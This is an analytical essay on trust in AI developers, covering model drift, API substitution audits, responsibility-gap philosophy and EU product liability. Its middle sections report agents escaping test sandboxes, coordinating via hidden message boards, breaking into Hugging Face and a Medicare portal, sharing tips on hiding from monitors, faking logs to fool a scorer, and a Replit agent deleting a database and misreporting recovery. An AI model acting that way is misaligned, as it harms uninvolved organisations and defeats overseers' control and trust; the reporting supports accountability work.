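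Outside researchers began measuring these changes before any of the incidents above. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. On 1,000 questions about whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84 to 51 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50 to 76 per cent. The prompt asked the models to think step by step. GPT-4 did so in March but had largely stopped by June, when its average answer was four characters long.

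Many people took the result as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that this confuses capability with behaviour, which developers often change through cheap fine-tuning. The first version of the study had tested the models only on prime numbers. When the critics tried 500 numbers that were not prime, the March model still nearly always answered "prime", while the June model nearly always answered "not prime". Testing only primes therefore made a change in the models' default answer look like a collapse in ability.

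Chen and colleagues' revised version, which gave the figures above, used equal numbers of primes and non-primes. A model that always gave the same answer would therefore score 50 per cent, about what the June model scored. Always giving the same answer cannot explain the March model's 84 per cent. Unlike the critics' test, the revision included numbers with small factors, so the March model may simply have spotted easy non-primes such as 16,450, which ends in a zero.

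The criticism is right about capability, but it doesn't solve the problem for users. If a company's software needs a model's answers in a certain format, the software will break when the model stops using that format, even if the model is still able to. OpenAI acknowledged in July 2023 that performance on some tasks might have got worse even though most measures had improved, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Simon Willison, a programmer who doubted that GPT-4 was declining, still asked in Willison (2023), *20th July 2023*, how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that kept changing in undocumented ways.

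Chen and colleagues knew which versions they were comparing. Researchers have since asked whether customers can tell if an API is running the model they are paying for. This is mainly a question for models whose weights are public, because many companies host them and each could save money by secretly running a cheaper substitute. Their customers need to trust the host as well as the developer.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested several ways of catching a dishonest host. A common way for hosts to save money is quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The researchers trained programs to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their quantised copies, and the programs were right about half the time, no better than chance. The same kind of program can tell unrelated models apart about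 98 per cent of the time. Asking a model what it is didn't help either. The models could usually name their family and developer, but they reliably answered fewer than 5 per cent of questions about their size or quantisation.

A dishonest host can make detection harder by using the substitute model for only some requests, or by recognising well-known test questions and sending those to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues found that checks are stronger when the host reveals the probabilities the model gave to its tokens, but several large providers did not offer these in March 2025. Cai and colleagues also discuss secure hardware that could certify which model had run, if the provider were willing to install it.

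Newer tests are better at catching partial substitution, but they require a copy of the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) is designed for models with public weights and aims to avoid questions that a dishonest host could recognise as a test. *API-TAIL* (October 2026) needs nothing from the host except the text of its answers. The auditor runs the genuine model herself and calculates how likely it was to produce each answer. The test has to allow for honest hosts setting up the same model in slightly different ways, and its designers required that it wrongly accuse any honest host no more than 10 per cent of the time.

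Only OpenAI and Anthropic can use such a method on their main models, because nobody else has the weights to compare with. A customer who wants to know whether one of these models has changed can ask the developer or compare the model's answers over time.

### How many prompts it takes to notice

Collecting answers works well for large changes and badly for small ones. Suppose a fault appears in a proportion p₁ of answers before an update and p₂ afterwards. A standard formula gives the number of prompts she must try on each version:

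n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives her an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change. If the fault rises from 2 to 4 per cent, n is about 1,140. Some other cases, all approximate:

| Fault rate before | Fault rate after | Prompts needed on each version |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% | 23 |
| 2% | 10% | 135 |
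| 2% | 4% | 1,140 |
| 0.2% | 0.4% | 11,700 |

Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days because the change was more like the one in the top row. A rise in the fault rate from 2 to 4 per cent is much harder to notice, though it would matter a great deal if the fault were bad medical advice. Someone who asks 20 questions a day would need 57 days on each version to detect it. She would also have to judge every answer correctly, keep her questions similar throughout, and start before the update, which she may not have been told about.

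Developers have far more data than individual users, yet Anthropic still missed declines in quality that its users had noticed. Users can pool their experience in online forums, but people also complain when nothing has changed. In both 2025 and 2026, Anthropic found the early reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

### What a record is worth after an update

A record of good behaviour is a reason to rely on a system only if the system in use is the one that earned the record. On 23 April 2025, a user might have had a year of sensible advice from GPT-4o. Two days later, the company was offering a changed model under the same name, and her experience was no longer good evidence of how it would answer if she asked whether to stop taking her medication.

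A model's track record keeps some of its value after an update, since most updates leave most behaviour unchanged. Suppose a user's experience justifies 99 per cent confidence in the next answer. She then learns of an update and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it has affected the kind of advice she wants. If it has, she would put the chance of a good answer at only 70 per cent. Her confidence should fall to 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.70, or about 96 per cent, which makes a bad answer nearly four times as likely as before. If nobody tells her about the update, she will continue to act as if the chance of a good answer were 99 per cent.

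Updates also repair faults. GPT-3.5 became much better at recognising primes between March and June 2023. OpenAI removed the flattery by changing the model again, and keeping the April version for the sake of constancy would have served its users badly. A snapshot keeps a model's faults as well as its strengths. A developer that never updated its models would deserve less trust than one that did, because it would be leaving its customers with defects it knew about.

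This reply is correct, but it counts only against the idea that a model should never change. If trusting a developer requires constancy, the developer can also meet that condition by telling users what has changed. OpenAI could have announced the April update, released it gradually and kept the old version available for those who wanted it, whatever the law required. Developers may have to make an urgent repair first and explain it afterwards, as OpenAI did that Sunday night.

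Notice has limits, however. A developer can tell users what it meant to change, but it cannot warn them about effects it has failed to foresee or detect. OpenAI expected the April update to be subtle, so an honest announcement would have described a modest improvement in the model's personality. Anthropic could not have warned anyone about bugs it had not found. Even when it did tell Claude Code users about the lower reasoning default in March 2026, and then made the setting more prominent, most users kept the default.

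Customers with enough at stake can make up for some of this themselves. A hospital can insist on a snapshot, test each new version on its own cases before switching, and keep testing in case the software around the model changes. Someone who asks a chatbot about her marriage has no test cases and no choice of version, so she depends on the developer to notice if the advice gets worse.

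## Agents that act outside their developers' control

A chatbot's bad advice does harm only if somebody follows it, but an agent can do harm by itself because it uses tools such as a web browser to pursue a goal through many steps. Its user may leave it working for hours without approving any of them. People who rely on an agent because they trust its developer therefore need the developer to control the agent as well as test it.

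Controlling an agent means being able to keep it within its task, notice when it leaves the task, and stop it and reverse what it did. In September 2026, a United Nations panel of scientists similarly described loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. That description leaves out noticing, but a developer can't stop an agent without knowing it has strayed. Until someone notices, the agent can keep doing harm, and stopping it later won't undo that harm.

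### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI used ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks, in each of which an agent receives a flaw in a program and must turn it into a working attack. According to a technical report OpenAI published that August, each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet. The company had turned off some of its usual safeguards because it could not measure how well a model attacks software if the model refuses to try.

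One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling with more safeguards. But most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release and had trained to persist at difficult tasks and work with other agents.

The main independent account comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

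OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. Some agents had tasks that were probably impossible, since no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the set. Agents with such tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and on 8 July they found that they could leave messages for one another in an internal service for installing software. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," one wrote in its reasoning. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

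Agents reached the public internet on 8 July. Two days later, one found login credentials left exposed online by users of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets. It posted them for the other agents. On 11 July, agents got into the systems that Hugging Face uses to serve its customers, and hundreds more dropped other work to help. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands in one place to having administrator powers over several groups of machines. By the time the attack ended on 13 July, they had copied four private collections of code and some private data.

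OpenAI describes the agents as looking for the answers to their tasks, but METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes that counted as proof of success. But in their reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained a code and reject one they had not earned. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

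OpenAI could have predicted that its agents would try to pass the test. As with Deep Blue, their goal was easier to foresee than their actions, but here the actions caused the harm. To foresee the attack, OpenAI would have had to guess that the agents would form a false belief about a scorer and break into another company to investigate it.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR found no wish to do damage either, but the agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, so a misunderstanding of the task's limits doesn't explain what they did. They joined because they expected the attack to help the other agents.

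Some agents also faked records of their own actions, which METR found in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. All the faking it found was small in scale, and the agents reasoned about fooling the scorer, never about fooling people. METR can't rule out that it missed subtler cases. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see, but METR found altered output in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. The two may be describing different records, but investigators need to know which records agents can alter.

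### How control failed

OpenAI's ability to keep agents within their task depended heavily on the sandbox, because the company had unintentionally trained the research model to look for ways around obstacles. Some training tasks could not be solved as intended, often because of a technical fault. Agents that found an improper solution still received a reward, which made them more likely to try something similar. One agent that had to recreate a program without seeing it found a way to copy the program and earned a reward. When OpenAI reviewed the records after the attack, it found that this kind of probing had become more common during one training run.

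OpenAI received several warnings before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents in an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' activity brought down the internal service, and investigators found that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it with tighter limits. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

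OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not yet understood the significance of agents communicating with one another.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It contained the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI began investigating after an alert about agents attacking its own systems. On 20 July, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. OpenAI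 disclosed its part on 21 July, ten days after its agents first broke in.

OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced, which examines agents' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but monitoring is easier to design for a known attack than for a new one. The method may also be less useful for GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning is harder to monitor.

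OpenAI also had only partial control over stopping the agents. Many of their runs ended early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. On 20 July, OpenAI began shutting down the tests and removing accounts that the agents had created. Three days later, staff reported that they had shut down everything that used the research model or closely related models, but on 29 July they found another version still running. Hugging Face could rebuild its machines and replace its passwords, but nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of private data once it has left the company's systems.

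Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure", Hindustan Times reports. OpenAI's account partly supports him. On 19 July, agents gained administrators' powers over a group of the company's cloud computers. OpenAI says this did not affect customers' data or the products they use.

Nearly all the evidence about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. METR agreed to investigate seven questions about the agents' behaviour and to leave out the company's safeguards, its response and its plans for preventing another attack. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says the report notes any omission important to its conclusions. In July, METR had called for investigations that would also trace such behaviour to particular training runs and check whether a developer's remedies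 address the cause. The Decoder reports that such investigations could take weeks or months.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into an Australian government website while researching public spending on medicine during an OpenAI evaluation. The model visited four government websites and used three of them as a member of the public would. The fourth was a portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked access to some information, the model broke in. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026) reports that it read non-public files and wrote files to the server.

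OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The company said the agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact relatively minor but the incident very serious.

The Medicare case is in one respect more troubling than the attack on Hugging Face, because the agent's task was one that a student or a journalist might give a product already on sale. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had been assigned hacking tasks, with safeguards against hacking turned off, so one might blame the test for what they did.

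OpenAI discovered the breach in August while reviewing its records because of the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September, 84 days after the agent got in, it told the government by emailing a publicly available address, The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public two weeks later. He criticised the delay and said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had not detected anything, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

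Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and he agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email.

OpenAI failed in two ways during the 84 days. It didn't notice the breach until August, so it couldn't have told anyone before then. Once it knew, it chose to wait. Honesty could have shortened only the second period, so someone who trusted OpenAI to be candid could still have not known about the breach for weeks.

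Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and notifies organisations before it fully understands what happened. The week before the hearing, it told the New South Wales government within 48 hours about another hack, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The new measures greatly improve OpenAI's detection and reporting of incidents, but they did not keep the agent behind that hack within its task.

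Kwon also suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. The advice is sensible, since criminals will use agents too. But as a response to the company's own accident, it seems to make other organisations responsible for protecting themselves from the company's agents.

### Other incidents

OpenAI's agents had also spent about two months using DseWiki, a little-used German programming wiki, as a message board. Fortune (2026) reports that they made more than 15,000 edits, sharing tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page. Researchers known as the Nightingale Collective reported this activity on 4 September, and the next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed it publicly, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment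 disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

OpenAI said it had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident and disclosed it at once, but had treated the wiki as an example of misalignment similar to behaviour it had already described. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that the company also admitted its disclosure practices needed to expand. The distinction may help engineers decide who should deal with a problem, but it did not reduce the work of the moderators, who had thousands of pages to delete.

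More cases came out as people looked for them. On 9 September, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported further findings by outside researchers. A week later, OpenAI described six more incidents in the first reports under its new disclosure rules (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 26 September, it had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents, according to *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (TechSpot, 2026). The company was spending more than $500,000 a day using its models to search about 50 petabytes of records. These numbers partly reflect how hard OpenAI was looking, so they can't show whether its agents misbehaved more than those of companies that had looked less.

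In July, Anthropic disclosed that it had found three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet during security tests and gained access to real organisations' systems. According to Anadolu Agency, the tests dated back to April. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, written by a manager at the security company Forescout, points out that the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic had different causes. In some, agents broke out of their sandbox, while in others someone had told the model it was in a simulation but left the internet connected by mistake. A model that attacks a real company after being told it is in a simulation may be keeping to its task, in which case the fault lies with whoever set up the test.

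The company running a model's test may not be its developer. OpenAI reported a mistake at Irregular, an outside company that was testing one of OpenAI's models, in which the model reached the internet and broke into a website. Irregular told OpenAI that other developers' models had been involved in related incidents in the same testing environment. A developer's control can therefore depend on contractors its customers have never heard of.

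Released products have failed too. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company whose product runs on other companies' models. By Lemkin's account, he told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted his live database. It then told him he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Someone who relies on an agent to report the damage it has done may give up on a repair that is still possible.

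| Case | Setting | Who noticed first | Time to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's security tests, with reduced safeguards | Hugging Face | 10 days from the first break-in to OpenAI's announcement |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | OpenAI's evaluation of an unreleased model | OpenAI, in August | 84 days to the government, 98 to the public |
| New South Wales, shortly before the October 2026 hearing | OpenAI's tests, with live monitoring | OpenAI | Within 48 hours to the government |
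| Anthropic's three incidents, from April 2026 | Security tests with configuration errors | Anthropic | About three to four months for the earliest tests |
| Replit, July 2025 | A customer's live project | The customer | Almost at once, by the customer |

### From tests to released products

Developers run agents in several settings, with different safeguards in each. In training, a mistake in setting up a task can change how the model behaves afterwards. In evaluations of dangerous abilities, developers may deliberately remove safeguards. Developers' own staff use agents for everyday work, often with access to valuable code. Before the attack, OpenAI had monitored agents' reasoning mainly where its staff used coding agents, and had paid less attention to research. Released products usually have the most protection, including filters for dangerous requests, standing instructions to stay within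 bounds and sometimes a second model that reviews risky actions.

OpenAI tested how much these protections would have helped. The instructions and software around its released coding agent could reduce a model's tendency to break into systems outside its task by more than 99%. In every run OpenAI checked, the reviewing model would have flagged most of the agents' dangerous actions. The company calls these results preliminary, and it ran the tests after it knew what the agents had done. They are still a good reason not to assume that a customer's agent will behave as the agents in ExploitGym did.

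Even if safeguards reduce an agent's serious oversteps a hundredfold, that may not be enough for a widely used product. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent seriously oversteps in one task out of 1,000 without safeguards and one in 100,000 with them. If customers give such agents 10 million tasks a day, the agents will still seriously overstep about 100 times a day. A reviewer that catches nine out of ten cases would miss ten a day, each of which might affect someone's bank account, email or medical records.

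The test failures show what a model may do when its safeguards are missing or fail. GPT-5.6 agents played a smaller part in the attack than the research model, but one ran commands on a Hugging Face server. Customers were already using GPT-5.6, protected partly by the filters and instructions around it. The failures also show that a model can harm people who don't use it, and can do so before it is released. Neither Hugging Face nor the Australian government was using the models that broke into its systems, and the model responsible for most of the Hugging Face attack was never going to be released to customers.

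Measures intended to make agents safer can have unexpected effects. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts or sent any email. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI suspected but was not certain that the cause was training the model to resist prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or message to take over an agent. If so, training the model to resist takeover by attackers made it more likely to act outside OpenAI's control in another way.

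### Published weights

OpenAI could eventually shut down its research model because it held all the copies. Some developers instead publish a model's weights and lose all three parts of control over the copies that other people make. Whoever runs a copy decides which tools it can use and which filters surround it. The developer receives no records of what the copy does, so it may never learn that an agent has gone wrong. The developer also can't switch off or recall the copy.

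A developer that has released a model's weights cannot force anyone to install an update. If it finds a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but the old version will keep working for anyone who ignores the request. Carmakers know that a recalled car has a registered owner, but a developer may not know who has copied a model's weights or how many people they have shared them with.

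Someone with the model's weights can also retrain it without asking the developer, even if the licence forbids it. They may remove its restraints on purpose or cause emergent misalignment by accident. Trust in the developer can then cover only the version it published, how carefully it tested that version, and how honestly it described the risks.

Hugging Face's investigation of the attack shows why some people still prefer models with published weights. Its staff needed an AI model to help analyse the intruder's actions, but the safeguards on commercial models couldn't distinguish someone responding to an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the staff used it to reconstruct a timeline of about 17,600 events, and the records, which contained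 stolen credentials, never left the company.

Outsiders can keep a model with published weights unchanged and examine it as closely as they like. METR could not query OpenAI's research model at all, and OpenAI said its own researchers no longer had access to it either. If OpenAI had published the weights, other researchers could have tried to reproduce the behaviour and challenged METR's interpretation of the model's motive.

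These advantages belong to whoever runs the copy. Hugging Face had engineers who could set up GLM 5.2, watch it and switch it off, so it had more control over that model than it could have had over a commercial one. Hugging Face's users had to trust it, rather than Z.ai, to respond to a fault. Someone attacked by a stranger's copy has no such relationship with the stranger or the developer.

### People who never chose to trust the developer

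Proxy trust begins with a decision to rely on a system. Many of the people these agents affected, including DseWiki's moderators, had made no such decision. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also took over a program belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base, although that customer had no part in OpenAI's tests.

If a user's trust in a company is unwarranted, she can protect herself by learning more about it or switching products. Whatever the moderators thought of OpenAI, they could not have protected their wiki by choosing another chatbot, because the wiki's safety depended on whether OpenAI controlled its agents.

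At the hearing in Sydney, Kwon said that OpenAI had work to do "to rebuild trust with the Australian people". Many Australians may have had little trust to begin with. The Straits Times cites a survey from that August in which 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity. People covered by Medicare had also relied on their government to protect its website, and the government had not noticed the breach. They might reasonably have trusted the government less afterwards, even though the agent belonged to an overseas company.

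## Who answers for behaviour nobody foresaw

OpenAI apologised to Australia for the Medicare breach, although nobody at the company had told the agent to break in or expected it to. Most people would think the company owed at least an apology. But we don't usually blame people for what they couldn't foresee or prevent. If developers can use the same excuse, nobody may be to blame for much of what their systems do.

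### The responsibility gap

This problem takes its name from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias argues that we can fairly hold someone responsible only if she knew the relevant facts and was free to act differently. We can use this test to decide whom to blame for what an ordinary machine does. The manual describes what the machine will do, so the operator controls it as long as it works as described. Someone who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

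Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias describes a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings after installation. He also describes a robot pet that learns to save its battery by galloping and then runs into a small child. Better engineering would not remove all such errors, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over these machines to be fairly held responsible for everything they do. He thinks it is unrealistic to give them up, which leaves society with harm for which nobody is to blame.

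Matthias was thinking mainly of machines that keep learning while people use them. A language model's weights usually stay the same between updates, so its developer can examine the version customers have and replace it if necessary. The developer therefore has more control than Matthias's lift manufacturer, but not much more knowledge, since a model can surprise the people who trained it even when its weights stay the same.

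If Matthias is right, proxy trust faces a serious problem. Trust in the thick sense requires someone who can let us down, and a developer can hardly let its customers down through something for which it is blameless. A customer harmed by an unforeseeable act would have no complaint against the company, so her trust in it would be misdirected even if the company still existed and responded to her.

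### A folder called "Wedding 2"

Suppose a customer asks an agent to free up space on her laptop. The agent deletes a folder called "Wedding 2" as a duplicate of one called "Wedding". The deleted folder contained the second half of her wedding photographs, and she has no backup. The developer had tested the agent on thousands of clean-ups, and the agent had always compared the contents of two folders before deleting either.

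On Matthias's view, the developer is not to blame, because nobody there chose this deletion or could have known about it. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *The ethics of designing artificial agents*, disagree. They picture an agent as controlled by a table, which the designer can see and the user cannot. They argue that the designer is fully responsible for the agent's behaviour if the agent cannot modify its table, and keeps a strong moral responsibility even if the agent can rewrite the whole table and learn. A trained model's weights are a table that it cannot modify while it works, so on their account the developer would be fully responsible. But the developer cannot tell from the weights what the agent will do with "Wedding 2". Matthias could accept their points about who built the table and still object that the developer had no way to know about the deletion.

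Lewis, Marsh and Pitt object that the people who market AI as trustworthy also claim that it is "beyond the control" of its creators once it is released. They call this an unacceptable attempt to evade responsibility. In 2020, for example, an algorithm assigned exam grades to school leavers in the United Kingdom, and in the outcry that followed, people said the algorithm had got it wrong. Lewis and colleagues reply that it had almost certainly done what people had programmed it to do.

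That is a fair account of the exam grades, but nobody told the agent to judge folders by their names. The charge of evasion would still apply if the developer had advertised the agent as safe to use with personal files. It could not then plead ignorance, because a developer that doesn't know what its agent will do should not promise that it is safe.

A critic can also blame the developer without claiming that it should have foreseen this deletion. The company gave its agent the power to delete files even though it knew the agent might do things no test had shown. Someone who keeps a tiger in his garden can foresee that it will bite a visitor, even if he cannot say which one. Matthias concedes something like this in a footnote, saying that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He calls this a different point and adds that there may have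 been no safe alternative to sell. It is different, but it matters more to the customer, because people decided to sell the agent and could have decided otherwise.

Matthias also denies that statistics help to assign responsibility. He says that knowing 97 per cent of lifts work almost perfectly is no guarantee against errors, so it does not tell us who is responsible for one. But statistics do seem to help. Suppose a developer estimates that its agent wrongly deletes something once in a million clean-ups, and customers ask for two million clean-ups a month. The developer cannot know whose files will disappear, but it can expect about two wrongful deletions a month. It can then ask whether keeping deleted files for 30 days would prevent most of the harm. If it leaves out such an easy precaution, it is to blame for that decision, and the customer can complain about it.

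The gap is therefore narrower than Matthias thinks, but some of it remains. The developer might have kept deleted files for 30 days, warned its customers honestly and had good reason to believe that the agent would do much more good than harm. If the agent then found a way that no one had thought of to erase the stored copies, it would be hard to say what the developer had done wrong.

### Whose instrument, and whose risk

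Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, denies that AI creates a special gap in responsibility. He is responding to Sven Nyholm, who describes people and AI systems as collaborating under human supervision. Köhler accepts that people supervise current systems but denies that the systems can collaborate with anyone. He compares them to animals that people use as instruments. We already hold people responsible for what they do by means of an animal, even though the animal acts partly on its own, and Köhler sees no difference in principle when the instrument is an AI system.

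It is hard to say whose instrument the agent was. The customer was using it to clear her laptop, so under Köhler's argument she may be responsible for losing her own photographs. The argument also depends on supervision, which Nyholm defines as having someone present who can stop the system or take over from it. A customer who leaves an agent running while she makes dinner is not supervising it in any useful sense. The argument works better for OpenAI's tests, where the company was both user and developer, though its supervision had lapsed too.

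In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, written after incidents in which agents escaped their containment, Burgess (2026) applies Promise Theory, which describes systems made of independent parts. Its basic rule is that no part can promise anything on behalf of another. Anyone who receives an offer can refuse it, so Burgess places responsibility downstream of the provider, with the agent's owner and, finally, with the person who chose to use it. He expects attempts to blame the provider to end in frustration, though he allows that negligence could change who is responsible.

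A customer can decline to use an agent, but she knows much less about it than its developer does and cannot refuse a deletion she doesn't foresee. DseWiki's moderators had no chance to decline at all. Burgess's rule about promises is more useful than his conclusion. Under that rule, if an agent makes its own decisions, its developer cannot promise on its behalf that it will leave the photographs alone. The developer can promise only what it will do itself, such as paying for lost files.

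Trystan Goetze uses the idea of moral entanglement to argue that the people who build autonomous systems can have something to answer for even when they are not to blame. In Bernard Williams's example, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own, and we would think it strange if he felt no worse than a bystander. In the same way, the developer's staff ought to contact the customer and try to recover her photographs, whereas people at an unconnected software company need only feel sorry for her. This view fits ordinary moral feeling, but it gives the customer nothing she can enforce.

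### Blame, explanation, repair and payment

People who ask whether a developer is responsible may want to know whether it is to blame, or whether it must explain what happened, put things right or pay. Lack of foresight affects each of these questions differently.

Blame depends the most on what the developer could have foreseen. A developer can be blameworthy without having foreseen the exact deletion, but only if it could have foreseen harm of that kind and done something about it.

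The duty to explain begins after the harm, so a developer still has it even if the harm was a surprise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people expect an account of what happened when something goes wrong, though complex systems make it harder to say who was responsible. The developer may never discover why the agent took "Wedding 2" for a copy, and to that extent it cannot take what Koskinen calls informed responsibility. But it can always account for its own conduct, including what it tested, what it knew, and when it found out.

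Repair means recovering the photographs if possible and preventing the agent from doing the same to other people. The developer has this duty even if it did not foresee the deletion, but it may be unable to fulfil all of it if it cannot explain why the deletion happened.

Legislators decide whether liability, the legal duty to pay, requires proof of fault. The European Union and California have made different choices.

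### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for damage that a defect causes, even if the manufacturer was not at fault. The new rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, following a correction published on 7 May 2026. The original text covered only products marketed after that date.

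An agent already on sale stays under the old rules until its developer substantially modifies it. A software update can count as a substantial modification if it makes the agent more dangerous and changes what it does in a way the developer did not foresee in the original risk assessment, so a lack of foresight can count against the developer.

The revised EU Product Liability Directive works through national laws, which member states had to have in force by 9 December 2026. By June, only Hungary had adopted its law, according to *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a survey by the law firm Jones Day. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that five days before the deadline, Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament.

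The owner of the wedding photographs would have to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. In the preamble, the European Union says that a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable" if that behaviour causes harm. A preamble only guides how courts interpret a law. The binding articles are less direct and require courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning.

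The developer could not avoid liability by warning her that AI makes mistakes, because warnings do not make a defective product safe. It also could not exclude its liability in the contract. This defeats the part of Burgess's argument that relies on users having accepted the risk in the terms and conditions.

Manufacturers are normally not liable for defects that arise after a product reaches the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software under their control, including an update or the lack of a necessary safety update. A manufacturer that can still supply updates counts as in control. A developer that changes its agent after release without telling users is therefore liable if the change later causes a defect.

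The rules on evidence also make it easier to prove a claim about an opaque system. If the customer has a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose what it knows, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. If proof is still too difficult because the technology is complex, she need only show that a defect is likely, without explaining how the agent works. Koskinen's rule requires someone who understands the instrument, but a claimant can win compensation even if nobody does.

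Foresight matters again in one of the remaining defences, which frees a manufacturer from liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed while it controlled the product. Izquierdo Grau, in *Development risks defence in the digital age*, calls this defence one of the pillars of product liability law. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, so a developer could not rely on the defence just by showing that its own tests had found nothing.

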